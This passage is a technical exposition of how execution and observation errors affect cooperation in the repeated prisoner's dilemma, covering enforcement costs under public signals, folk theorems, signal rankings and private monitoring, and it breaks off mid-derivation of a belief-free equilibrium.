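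In *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, Ioannou simulated simple programs that evolved by playing the repeated game, and perception errors lowered their fitness more than implementation errors did. This matches the ranking of areas but supports it only indirectly, because fitness also depends on how the programs react to errors. The ranking of areas also assumes that payoffs depend on signals. When payoffs depend on the true actions, as with the two farms, only execution errors contract the feasible set.

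### When only cooperation can fail

Someone who intends to cooperate may lack the money to do so, but hardly anyone cooperates by accident. Many models therefore let intended cooperation fail with probability e and assume that intended defection always succeeds. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* makes this assumption about people deciding whether to help a stranger, and adds a separate error for the observers who judge them.

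The formula for R_E stays as it was, since it involves only intended cooperation. The others become

S_E = (1 − e)S + eP

T_E = (1 − e)T + eP

P_E = P

The corner (S, T) moves in a straight line towards (P, P), which stays fixed. In the example, R_E is 1 − e, so the whole rhombus is scaled by 1 − e about (0, 0). Its area is 1.62 at e = 0.1, 1.28 at 0.2 and 0.98 at 0.3, and it reaches zero only when cooperation never succeeds.

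Two players who intend to cooperate earn 0.9 at e = 0.1 whether errors are one-sided or two-sided. The region is smaller with two-sided errors because accidental cooperation also raises the payoff of mutual defection and narrows the payoff gap between exploiter and exploited. One-sided execution errors keep the region inside the error-free region, but one-sided observation errors do not.

### What an executed action reveals

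Even under perfect monitoring, a player sees the other's action but must infer the intention behind it. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) describe the actions in such a game as "only a noisy or implicit signal" of the players' intentions.

How much a defection reveals depends on what the observer already believed. At e = 0.1, a player who intended to defect is nine times as likely to do so as one who intended to cooperate. If X thought the two intentions equally likely, then after seeing Y defect, X should be 90% sure that Y meant to. If X was 95% sure that Y meant to cooperate, that figure is only about 32%. With one-sided errors, which only turn intended cooperation into defection, a cooperative act proves that the player intended it, but a defection could still be a mistake.

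The uncertainty is public because both players see the same pair of executed actions, and each knows that the other has seen it. They can disagree about what Y intended but not about what Y did. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, the computer told players when it had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped the other player's. They classify this as public monitoring and note that it meets the "identifiability" conditions that a folk theorem for noisy public signals requires. Roughly, the signals must let players tell one player's deviation from another's. They can do so easily here because X's executed action depends on X's intention but not on Y's. By contrast, in a cartel whose members see only the market price, a low price doesn't show which firm overproduced.

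If a referee announces intentions after every round, the grim-trigger threshold in the example is 0.5(1 − 2e) divided by 1.5(1 − 2e), or 1/3 at every error rate below 1/2. Execution errors lower the payoff from cooperation but don't make cooperation harder to sustain, as long as the players know what was intended. Under misreading, the threshold rose to 0.83 at η = 0.3 even with a referee.

In Rand and colleagues' version of the game, cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the other player 3, the error rate is 1/8, and the chance of another round is 7/8. Players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium if they see each other's intentions, but permanent defection is the only equilibrium if they see only executed actions. Any given pair of intended actions yields the same expected payoffs in both cases, so the difference in equilibria comes entirely from what players observe.

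### Adjusting benefits and costs, and where that falls short

Since one-sided execution errors multiply b and c by the same factor, a modeller can replace both with their expected values and keep using the error-free theory. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) do something close to this in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. In indirect reciprocity, people help others they may never meet again because helping earns them a good reputation with everyone else. In each round of the model, a donor can give up c to give a recipient b, and a shared norm then labels the donor good or bad.

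They replace b with (1 − e)b and c with (1 − e)c, and they also adjust the norm's judgement. A donor who intends to help receives the label for helping with probability 1 − e and the label for refusing with probability e. This further step matters, as the norm called stern judging shows. It gives a good label to donors who help the good or refuse the bad, and a bad label to everyone else. Under this norm, a good label is worth one round's expected benefit, (1 − e)b. Intending to help a good recipient wins the label with probability 1 − e and costs (1 − e)c on average. Helping therefore pays if

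(1 − e) × (1 − e)b > (1 − e)c, that is, if b/c > 1/(1 − e).

At e = 0.3 the benefit must be at least 1.43 times the cost. Adjusting only b and c does not account for this requirement, because their ratio stays the same. Glynatsi and colleagues also model an error in which onlookers mistake a refusal for help. That error does not change b or c, since the recipient still gets what the donor actually gave, but it raises the required ratio in exactly the same way. An execution error therefore harms payoffs and, separately, information, but the adjusted b and c capture only the harm to payoffs.

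The shortcut also overstates what people earn. With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and one failure in ten, the adjusted surplus from helping is 0.9 per round. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), which applies the same adjustments, finds that the best stable norm without costly punishment yields (1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e), or about 0.82. Donors who fail to help lose their good reputation, and others refuse to help them. About one person in eleven has a bad reputation at any time. For small error rates, cooperation falls by about twice the error rate. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* derives a multiplier of this kind for a wider family of norms, and the multiplier is larger when a norm restores good reputations more slowly.

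*Misperception influence on zero-determinant strategies in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* represents both execution and observation errors by replacing the payoffs T, R, P and S with a different set. This is enough to draw the feasible region, but it leaves out how errors alter the course of play. Another method keeps the original payoffs and builds the errors into the strategies. If each intended move is flipped with probability e, a player who means to cooperate with probability p does so with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) uses this rule for what it calls a "trembling hand". The two methods give the same average payoffs if the players ignore each other's moves, but can differ if the players react to them, because errors then change how often each outcome occurs.

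*The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) calculates the effects of errors for the sixteen deterministic strategies that respond only to the last round. Execution errors make a player who always defects cooperate occasionally, but misreading has no effect on this strategy because it ignores the other player's moves. Both kinds of error change tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, in the same way. For some pairs of strategies, small execution errors have almost no effect on how often each outcome occurs, while for others the shift is five times the error rate.

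Even an error rate that barely changes the adjusted payoffs can overturn a result. At e = 0.001, R_E in the example is 0.999. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) uses an indicator of how far repetition favours cooperation, where smaller positive values are better. For deterministic strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, it reports that the indicator jumps from 5 to infinity as soon as errors are possible. When strategies also respond to a player's own last move, the indicator remains positive at low error rates. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that almost all of its "partner" strategies, which sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, remain approximate equilibria when errors are very rare, so a player can gain only slightly by deviating.

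## The cost of enforcing cooperation when both players see the same noisy signal

Even if errors leave the expected stage-game payoffs unchanged, they reduce what players can gain from cooperating, because players who punish bad signals will sometimes punish when nobody has defected. To isolate this loss, we can adjust the realised payoffs so that the expected payoffs stay at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 whatever the error rate. The feasible set is then always the same rhombus, with (1, 1) at one corner, but the equilibrium set can still shrink. How far it shrinks depends mainly on who bears the punishment.

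Suppose all signals are public, so the players always agree on when to punish. With private signals they may disagree, which creates a further problem.

### Punishing both players together

After each round, the players see one public signal, which is good with probability p if both cooperated and with a lower probability q if one of them defected. The players are in a strongly symmetric equilibrium, meaning that they always behave alike and so switch to defection together. A cartel whose members all cut their prices after a bad month behaves this way.

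Let V be the highest average payoff that such an equilibrium can give each player. If both cooperate in the first round, V combines that round's payoff with V_g and V_b, the average payoffs that follow a good and a bad signal:

V = (1 − δ)R + δ[pV_g + (1 − p)V_b]

A player who defects in the first round gets T instead of R but lowers the probability of a good signal from p to q. Defecting doesn't pay if

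δ(p − q)(V_g − V_b) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

Whatever follows a signal is itself a symmetric equilibrium of the same game, so V_g cannot exceed V. If we replace V_g with V in the first equation and give the gap V_g − V_b its smallest permitted value, we get

V ≤ (1 − δ)R + δV − (1 − δ)(T − R)(1 − p)/(p − q)

and so

V ≤ R − (T − R)(1 − p)/(p − q).

If both players defect in the first round instead, the same reasoning shows that V is at most P.

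Defecting against a cooperator gains a player T − R in that round but raises the probability of a bad signal only from 1 − p to 1 − q. To deter defection, each bad signal must therefore reduce a player's future payoffs by at least (T − R)/(p − q), measured in single-round payoffs. Two cooperators still see a bad signal with probability 1 − p in every round, so their average payoff per round cannot exceed R − (1 − p)(T − R)/(p − q). This bound does not depend on the discount factor, so greater patience cannot raise it.

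The bound depends on the signal only through L = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is how many times as likely a bad signal is after a defection as under mutual cooperation. The bound equals R − (T − R)/(L − 1). A signal that is bad 1% of the time under cooperation and 9% of the time after a defection therefore gives the same bound as one that is bad 10% and 90% of the time.

The observation-error model has one signal about each player's action. Suppose that both signals are public and their errors independent. The players can then choose which combinations of signals to punish, and they do best to punish only when both signals are bad. This happens with probability η² if both cooperate and η(1 − η) if one defects, so L is (1 − η)/η and the bound becomes

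R − (T − R)η/(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.9375. If the players punished whenever at least one signal was bad, a defection would make a punishable outcome only 4.8 times as likely, and the bound would fall to 0.87. That rule does worse because it punishes both players when the signal about X is bad and the signal about Y is good. Y can make this combination less likely by defecting, so punishing it encourages Y to defect.

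In *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games*, Kim and Obara (2023) derive the same formula for a single public signal that shows whether both players cooperated and is wrong with probability η. The formula also gives the highest value at which a player using an equalizer strategy can fix the other's average payoff.

In the example, the bound falls to 0.83 at η = 0.2, to 0.63 at η = 0.3, and to the payoff of mutual defection at η = 0.4. Above that rate, players who always punish together cannot sustain cooperation, although (1, 1) is still feasible and the signals are still right more often than wrong.

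### Why more patience does not recover the loss

If δ is high enough, players can reach the bound exactly. In Kim and Obara's construction, they cooperate until a bad signal appears, and a public lottery then decides whether they keep cooperating or defect for ever. In the example, with η = 0.1 and a single signal, this works for any δ of at least 0.4. Every bad signal has to end cooperation at δ = 0.4, but only about 7% need to at δ = 0.9, and less than 1% at δ = 0.99. More patient players can punish less often, but they lose more from permanent defection because they care more about future rounds, and these two effects cancel exactly.

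If the players have separate signals and punish only when both are bad, the bound is the same but they need a δ of at least 0.87, whereas 1/3 was enough without errors. The event they punish is ten times rarer under cooperation, so the threat has to be larger.

If the game goes on long enough, players who follow such a strategy will end up in permanent defection even though neither defected first. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-then-Punish* that a statistical test can avoid this. In their model, players see each other's actions exactly but not the probabilities with which the others chose them. A test that accumulates evidence over all past rounds can keep the probability of ever punishing a compliant player below any chosen level. However, their equilibrium result for this test covers only deviations that a player repeats identically in every round. The bound above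 requires that every single defection be deterred, and a test that tolerates occasional lapses can escape the bound only by dropping that requirement.

### Adding the contraction of the feasible set

If realised payoffs stay fixed as errors increase, the players bear the cost of enforcement on top of the contraction. With misreading, mutual cooperation yields R_E = 1 − 1.5η in the example and the gain from defecting stays at 0.5, so the best symmetric payoff is

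1 − 1.5η − 0.5η/(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.1, the contraction reduces the cooperative payoff by 0.15 and enforcement reduces it by another 0.0625, leaving about 0.79. The enforcement loss grows faster than the contraction as η rises, and at η = 0.3 the two are 0.375 and 0.45. Mutual defection yields 1.5η, which equals the cooperative payoff at η = 1/4. The contraction alone would make cooperation no better than mutual defection at η = 1/3, and the enforcement loss alone would do so at η = 0.4.

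Enforcing cooperation lowers payoffs less when the errors are in execution than when they are in observation. Both players see the executed actions, so an accidental defection acts like a wrong signal. An error also reduces what a player gains by intending to defect, from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − 2e), which exactly offsets the weaker evidence of intentions. Enforcement therefore lowers the payoff by only 0.5e, and the best symmetric payoff is 1 − e − 0.5e = 1 − 1.5e.

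| Error rate | Expected payoffs fixed | Misreading, realised payoffs fixed | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | no cooperation | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | no cooperation | no cooperation | no cooperation |

The bound assumes that the players are patient enough to reach it, and often they are not. In the game that Rand and colleagues studied, which had an error rate of 1/8, the best symmetric payoff is 0.625, compared with 0.125 for mutual defection. Players who punish only when both have defected would need a δ of about 0.97 to reach 0.625, but the chance of another round was only 7/8, or 0.875.

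### Taking from one player and giving to the other

The payoff loss from enforcing cooperation described so far comes entirely from lowering both players' future payoffs at once. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which patient players can avoid almost all of this loss.

Suppose again that there is a separate public signal about each player. After a bad signal about X, the players can lower X's future average payoff by an amount t and raise Y's by the same amount. This deters X as effectively as a joint punishment would, but leaves the players' total payoff unchanged. Y's gain does not tempt Y to defect, because Y's action does not affect the signal about X. If both signals are bad, the two transfers cancel.

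The transfer deters X if δ(1 − 2η)t ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R). In the example with η = 0.1, t must be at least about 0.069 at δ = 0.9 and 0.0063 at δ = 0.99. The players can't pay each other money, so X makes the transfer in later play by cooperating in more rounds while Y defects.

At the corner (1, 1), any shift of payoff from one player to the other lowers the total. From (0.98, 0.98), either player can gain up to 0.04 at the other's expense while the total stays at 1.96. At δ = 0.9, a single bad signal would require a larger shift than that, but at δ = 0.99, even six bad signals in a row about the same player would require a total shift within that limit.

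Over many rounds, bad luck could still push the players to the edge of the region, so the proof has to show that they can always make the next transfer. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, outline a proof that draws a small disc of payoff pairs inside the region and shows that, from any pair in the disc, the players can provide incentives using future payoffs that also lie in the disc. A sideways transfer from a point on the rim ends slightly outside the disc because the rim curves away. The transfer is proportional to 1 − δ, so the overshoot is proportional to (1 − δ)².

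The actions played in the current round make room for this overshoot. Suppose the pair on the rim is (0.98, 0.98) and both players cooperate. Each receives 1 now, slightly more than the promised average, so the payoffs promised for later can be slightly lower. This moves the starting point of the transfer into the disc by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. When δ is close enough to 1, this inward step is larger than the overshoot, so the promised payoffs stay in the disc.

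With separate signals, sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoff pair inside the feasible region that gives both of them more than P, at every error rate below 1/2. At η = 0.4, joint punishment does no better than permanent defection, while individual punishment can bring very patient players as close to (1, 1) as they like. For such players, noise in public signals does not shrink the equilibrium set if expected payoffs are held fixed.

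### What the signals must reveal

Individual punishment requires signals that distinguish one player's defection from the other's. An *Erratum* to the 1994 article restates the exact condition, which the article calls pairwise identifiability. Each player has a matrix whose rows give the probabilities of the public outcomes under each of that player's actions, with the other player's action held fixed. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The condition is that the two matrices stacked together have a rank one less than the sum of their separate ranks.

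In the prisoner's dilemma, starting from mutual cooperation, this comes down to three lists of probabilities. At η = 0.1 and with separate signals, they are as follows:

| | Both signals good | Only X's bad | Only Y's bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| **X defects** | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Y defects** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

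No row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the condition holds. But if the only signal is either good or bad, each row has two entries, so one of any three rows is always a weighted sum of the others. The condition then fails at mutual cooperation, and the signal does not show which player to punish, however accurate it is.

The transfers also depend on δ, which real players seldom know exactly. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore look for strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ. They find that a folk theorem still holds if there is a separate public signal about each player and the players share a lottery.

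### When nobody can tell who defected

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) gave an early example in which the loss remains. Two partners work on a joint project in every round, and neither can see how hard the other works. The probability that the project succeeds is the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of *a* costs a partner *ka*².

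When k = 2.8, each partner would choose an effort of 0.18 in a single round and earn 0.268 on average. If both raised their effort to 0.36, the project would succeed 71% of the time and each would earn 0.357, the most they can both get. But a failure doesn't reveal whether either partner put in less effort. To make an effort of 0.36 worthwhile, the punishment after each failure has to take as much from each partner as a success gives them. Failures would occur in 29% of rounds, so the punishments would leave each partner with only 0.07, far less than the 0.268 they would earn without trying to cooperate.

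The partners do better by working harder. If each makes an effort of 0.5, success is certain, and they can threaten to return to the low efforts for ever after the first failure. They never carry out this threat, but the extra work reduces each partner's payoff to 1 − k/4, or 0.30. Radner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the partners a higher average than this at any discount factor below 1. For k between about 2.79 and 3, this rules out every efficient pair of payoffs, including unequal ones. If the partners did not discount the future, they could reach full efficiency, so the set of equilibrium payoffs changes abruptly when the discount factor reaches 1.

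The loss arises because both partners' efforts are hidden. If one partner's effort were visible, only the other would need rewards and punishments tied to success, and the visible partner's payoff could offset them by moving in the opposite direction. When both need rewards after a success, the feasible set must include payoffs that exceed both partners' averages, so those averages must lie some distance inside its boundary.

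Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma fall in a similar way if there is only one signal with two values. In an example that Cavounidis and colleagues take from a textbook, two cooperators get 2 each, a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1, and two defectors get 0. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.8 if one defects and 0.1 if both do. The bound for joint punishment is 2 − 0.1/0.1 = 1, half the payoff of full cooperation. Even if the players behave differently from each other, their payoffs add up to at most 2 in any equilibrium in which they use public signals and do not randomise their actions.

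Randomising raises the best equal payoff slightly, from 1 to about 1.04. One defection barely changes the signal in this example, but a second changes it a lot, so if each player sometimes defects on purpose, a further defection by the other is easier to detect. However, players will randomise only if cooperating and defecting give them the same payoff, and the future rewards that make the payoffs equal depend on the exact value of δ. Cavounidis and colleagues show that such play cannot be an equilibrium at every high δ, so players who know only that δ is high lose this gain.

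Randomising can help much more if players base their later behaviour on their own past actions as well as the public signal. In *Check Your Partners' Behavior by Randomization*, Kandori (1999) has players randomise privately and compares the idea to random auditing. These strategies achieve full efficiency in a version of the partnership game, so the inefficiency that Radner and colleagues found doesn't hold for every variant of the game and every kind of strategy.

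Players can also gain by taking turns. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) computes an upper bound on the equilibrium set for any given δ. One example uses the same four payoffs as Cavounidis and colleagues, but the signal is good with probability 2/3 when neither player defects, 1/2 when one does and 1/4 when both do. The formula for joint punishment gives 2 − (1/3)/(1/6) = 0, so players who are always treated alike gain nothing from repetition.

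The players can do better by treating each other unequally. Suppose that in some rounds only X is meant to cooperate. Y has no reason to deviate by cooperating, so the players can blame a bad signal on X and shift payoff from X to Y without reducing the total. These rounds yield a total of 2. If the players take turns in the two roles and are patient enough, they can get close to 1 each. In Karabegovic's computation, the set contains only mutual defection when δ is 0.8 or lower, and it is larger at δ = 0.9.

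Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, attribute the well-known inefficiency of cartel models to the assumption that all firms behave alike. When every firm produces the same amount, a low price is equally strong evidence against each of them. They report that if firms may follow different strategies, the loss approaches zero as the firms become more patient. In the partnership game, they attribute the loss to the signal, because the partners can choose among many levels of effort but the project has only two outcomes.

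### Do better signals always help?

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that the set of equilibrium payoffs expands when the public signal improves in David Blackwell's sense, meaning that adding random noise to the better signal reproduces the worse one. For example, a signal that is wrong 10% of the time is better than one that is wrong 20% of the time, because randomly flipping some readings of the first produces the second.

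Players with a better signal can always imitate a worse one. After each signal, they can promise each other the average of the future payoffs that would have followed once the noise had been added. Each player then faces the same expected consequences of cooperating and defecting as under the worse signal, so any equilibrium under that signal remains one. The result covers equilibria in pure strategies, where players do not randomise, and holds at any fixed discount factor δ. Kim and Obara note that Kandori adjusts the realised payoffs so that the expected payoffs stay the same.

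Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose one signal is wrong 10% of the time, while another is wrong only 5% of the time when it arrives but doesn't arrive in half of all rounds. Neither is a noisy version of the other, because the second is more accurate when it arrives but often gives no information. Kim and Obara call the first a "weighted garbling" of the second, meaning that adding noise to a suitable selection of the second's reports reproduces the first. They prove that, as δ approaches 1, the second signal supports at least as large an equilibrium set as the first.

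With joint punishment in the running example, the two bounds are 0.9375 for the signal that always arrives and 0.972 for the one that arrives half the time. Patient players can ignore the rounds without a signal and punish more severely when a bad one arrives. Less patient players cannot make the punishment severe enough. The signal that always arrives sustains cooperation from δ = 0.4 and the other only from about 0.53, so the less accurate signal is more useful between these values.

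For some kinds of equilibrium, Blackwell's ranking of signals does not determine which signal allows higher payoffs. *Less is More* presents a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the equilibrium set grows, and approaches full efficiency, as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. This is compatible with Kandori's theorem, which covers only pure strategies.

### Trading patience against precision

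The folk theorem fixes the signals and lets δ approach 1, so it doesn't show how much patience makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive a limit on cooperation that combines the two. In any equilibrium, and for any way of deviating,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

All three quantities are averages over all rounds, with later rounds discounted. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from round to round.

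Detectability measures how differently the signals behave when a player deviates. For each possible signal, take its probability under cooperation minus its probability after a defection, and divide by the former. Then square the result and average over the signals that cooperation produces. For a signal with error rate η, a good report gives (1 − 2η)/(1 − η) and a bad one gives −(1 − 2η)/η. The average of the squares is

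(1 − 2η)²/(1 − η) + (1 − 2η)²/η = (1 − 2η)²/[η(1 − η)].

| η | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | 7.1 | 2.25 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.0016 |

A player's future payoff must depend on the signal to deter a deviation that raises the current payoff. When detectability is low, a deviation changes the signal probabilities only slightly, so the future payoff must vary a lot across signals for the expected loss to offset the gain. With discount factor δ, the variance of the future payoff must be at least [(1 − δ)/δ]² times the squared gain, divided by the detectability.

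The second step uses the fact that future payoffs consist of payoffs in later rounds, so they can vary with today's signal only if payoffs in those rounds vary too. Each round's signal requires some new variation, and these requirements add up, but their total cannot exceed the variation in the payoffs that the players receive. The last step averages over all the rounds, which gives the bound.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ) because the variation in payoffs needed to deter defection adds up across rounds. The players could deter even a very tempting defection in one round by staking much of their future on that round's signal, but they cannot use the same variation in payoffs again to deter defections in other rounds. Earlier bounds, which were based on one round at a time or on a permanent switch to one action, grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ).

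In the running example, a player gains 0.5 by defecting in any round in which they would have cooperated. If a player cooperates in a share c of rounds, always defecting gains 0.5c and has a detectability of c times the figure in the table. The inequality then becomes

c ≤ 4 × δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance,

where the detectability is now the figure from the table. Payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, so their variance is at most 1. At δ = 0.9 and η = 0.49, each player can cooperate in no more than about 6% of rounds. With the same δ and η = 0.1, the bound hardly matters, since it allows the two players an average payoff of up to 0.998.

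The bound applies to every strategy, and to private as well as public signals. It applies even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and tells the players what to do, which is the most effective use they could make of the information.

The bound depends on the product of δ/(1 − δ) and detectability, so greater patience can offset less accurate signals. An error rate of 0.1 gives about 43 times the detectability of an error rate of 0.4. Players with an error rate of 0.4 therefore need a δ of about 0.997 to face the same bound as players with an error rate of 0.1 and a δ of 0.9.

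Meeting more often doesn't necessarily help. If two firms review their prices every week instead of every month, δ is higher because the next round comes sooner, but each review uses only a week's data. When information arrives at a steady rate, detectability and 1 − δ both shrink, but their ratio stays the same.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If there is a separate public signal about each player, detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, then the players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that both prefer to mutual defection. The gap between the two results is wide. In a version of the game with very frequent rounds and payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S, an average payoff of 0.9 is impossible if the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is below 2, and certainly achievable once the ratio reaches about 340.

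## Why private signals undermine punishment, and how cooperation is restored

Both players know when a punishment is due if the signal is public, but if signals are private, a player who has seen a bad one has to guess what the other has seen. Grim trigger then stops being an equilibrium, even if signals are wrong only one time in a hundred. Economists have found several ways to restore cooperation, which rely on different assumptions about the signals and the players' patience. As before, the expected payoffs are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 at every error rate, so any loss comes from poor information alone.

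### Why nobody pulls the trigger

Suppose X and Y both follow grim trigger with δ = 0.9, and each independently misreads the other's move with probability 0.01. Both cooperate in the first round, but X sees a bad signal. X knows grim trigger starts by cooperating, so X concludes the signal is wrong. X now has to predict Y's next move, which depends on what Y saw. With probability 0.99, Y saw a good signal and will go on cooperating.

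X can carry on as if nothing had happened or defect for ever. X's average payoffs from then on are:

| | Y is still cooperating | Y has also seen a bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| **X carries on with grim trigger** | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| **X defects for ever** | 0.15 | 0 |

At odds of 99 to 1 that Y cooperated, continuing to cooperate is worth 0.85 to X and defecting is worth 0.15. Punishing would set off mutual defection with a partner who has almost certainly done nothing wrong, so X ignores the bad signal. But Y can work this out too, and can defect in the first round, gain 0.5 and lose nothing. Only the threat of punishment kept Y cooperating, and X has no reason to carry it out.

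With a public signal X would punish, because Y would have seen the same bad signal and X would expect Y to defect.

A less patient X might be readier to punish, but with independent errors this doesn't help. X should carry on if the probability that Y is still cooperating is above a threshold, which in the example is

0.5(1 − δa)/[δ(1 − 2η)],

where *a* is the probability that neither player misreads when both cooperate. The threshold is about 7% in the case above and rises as δ falls. Grim trigger needs X's belief to be below the threshold after a bad signal and above it after good ones. But X's own signal says nothing about what Y saw, so after the first round X is 99% sure of Y whichever signal arrived. If X then sees only good signals, the belief slips to 98.99%, because in every round Y may have seen a false bad signal. No threshold makes X defect at 99% and cooperate at 98.99%.

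Bhaskar and Obara show that the pure strategy can still be an equilibrium if the errors tend to occur together. After a bad signal in the first round, the probability that Y saw a good one is ε/(ε + ξ). Suppose each player misreads 10% of the time, with both misreading together in 8% of rounds (ξ) and each alone in only 2% (ε). X is only 20% sure that Y is still cooperating after a bad signal in the first round, but at least 97.5% sure after any run of good ones. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in this example for δ between about 0.41 and 0.83. Above 0.83, players value cooperation so highly that even a 20% chance of saving it makes them keep cooperating after a bad signal, so the threat to punish fails again.

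Independent signals cause the same problem for strategies other than grim trigger. According to Sekiguchi's *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2000), Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 1991 that if signals are independent, players in a pure-strategy equilibrium play a Nash equilibrium of the single round in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means permanent defection. To do better, players have to randomise, or at least be indifferent between actions.

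### Starting with some doubt

X ignored the bad signal because X was certain that Y had cooperated. In 1997, Sekiguchi removed that certainty by having each player secretly choose between grim trigger and permanent defection in the first round, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between the two. A bad signal is then evidence that the other player chose permanent defection.

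With the error rate again at 0.01 but δ at 0.35, each player chooses grim trigger with probability 0.96, which is also the threshold a player's belief must exceed for them to cooperate. After a bad signal in the first round, X puts the probability that Y is still cooperating at 0.18 instead of 0.99, so X defects. After a good signal, that probability rises to almost 0.99, and X cooperates.

If the first bad signal comes much later, X is by then nearly sure that Y did not start as a defector. The likely explanations are that X has just misread Y, or that Y misread X in the previous round and has begun to punish. Each involves one error, so they are about equally likely. X's belief that Y is still cooperating therefore drops to just under one half, which is below the threshold, so X defects.

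The argument requires a threshold above one half, so the players can't be too patient. With an error rate of 0.01, it works in the example for δ between about 0.34 and 0.51. More patient players can split the game into several separate games, a device Glenn Ellison introduced. With δ = 0.9, they can play ten games, the first in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on. Consecutive rounds of each game are ten rounds apart, so its effective discount factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Each player's average payoff is then about 0.94. If the players share a public lottery, they can instead start afresh with probability 0.61 after every round, which has the same effect.

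*On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) considers strategies that never return to cooperation after a defection. It shows that if the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives payoffs close to those from mutual defection. Ellison's device avoids this result because a defection in one of the ten games does not affect play in the other nine.

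Sekiguchi's original proof covered only some prisoner's dilemmas and only the efficient outcome, (1, 1). Obara's *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (1999) extended it to every prisoner's dilemma by working out what a player should do at intermediate beliefs. Bhaskar had separately reached much the same result, and the two then wrote a joint paper that also reaches uneven payoffs. In the running example, the most lopsided payoff pair that both players would accept is (4/3, 0). To approach it at δ = 0.9, X defects while Y almost always cooperates, and after each round a public lottery ends this phase with probability 0.056. When it ends, X switches to grim trigger if the last signal about Y was good and to permanent defection if it was bad. Y accepts a loss of 0.5 per round for the sake of the cooperation that follows. Together with the lottery, this construction gives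 every feasible payoff pair that both players prefer to mutual defection, provided that errors are rare enough. The proof requires either that joint errors be at least as likely as an error by one given player alone, or that defecting gain at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector. The running example meets the second condition.

These results hold in the limit as the error rate goes to zero. At an error rate of 0.01, the mixture of grim trigger and defection gives each player a payoff of at most 0.98 in the example. At 0.1 it gives at most 0.77, because false alarms soon end cooperation for good.

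### Making the other player indifferent

A second method uses belief-free equilibria, in which each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen. Piccione (2002), in *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring*, used strategies of this kind with infinitely many internal states to prove a partial folk theorem for almost perfect signals. Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found much simpler strategies of this kind. Bhaskar and Obara report that Piccione's theorem needed a payoff condition roughly opposite to their own.

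In the running example, Y needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. While cooperating, Y switches to defection with probability *s* after a bad signal and keeps cooperating after a good one. While defecting, Y returns to cooperation with probability *s* after a good signal and keeps defecting after a bad one.

Suppose Y is cooperating. By defecting, X gains 0.5 at once but raises the probability of a bad signal from η to 1 − η. Let V₁ and V₀ be X's average payoffs when Y is cooperating and defecting. X is indifferent if

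δ(1 − 2η)s(V₁ − V₀) = 0.5(1 − δ).

The condition is the same when Y is defecting, because X gives up 0.5 by cooperating then and raises the chance of a good signal by 1 − 2η. Solving for the two payoffs gives

V₁ = 1 − 0.5η/(1 − 2η) and V₀ = 0.5η/(1 − 2η).

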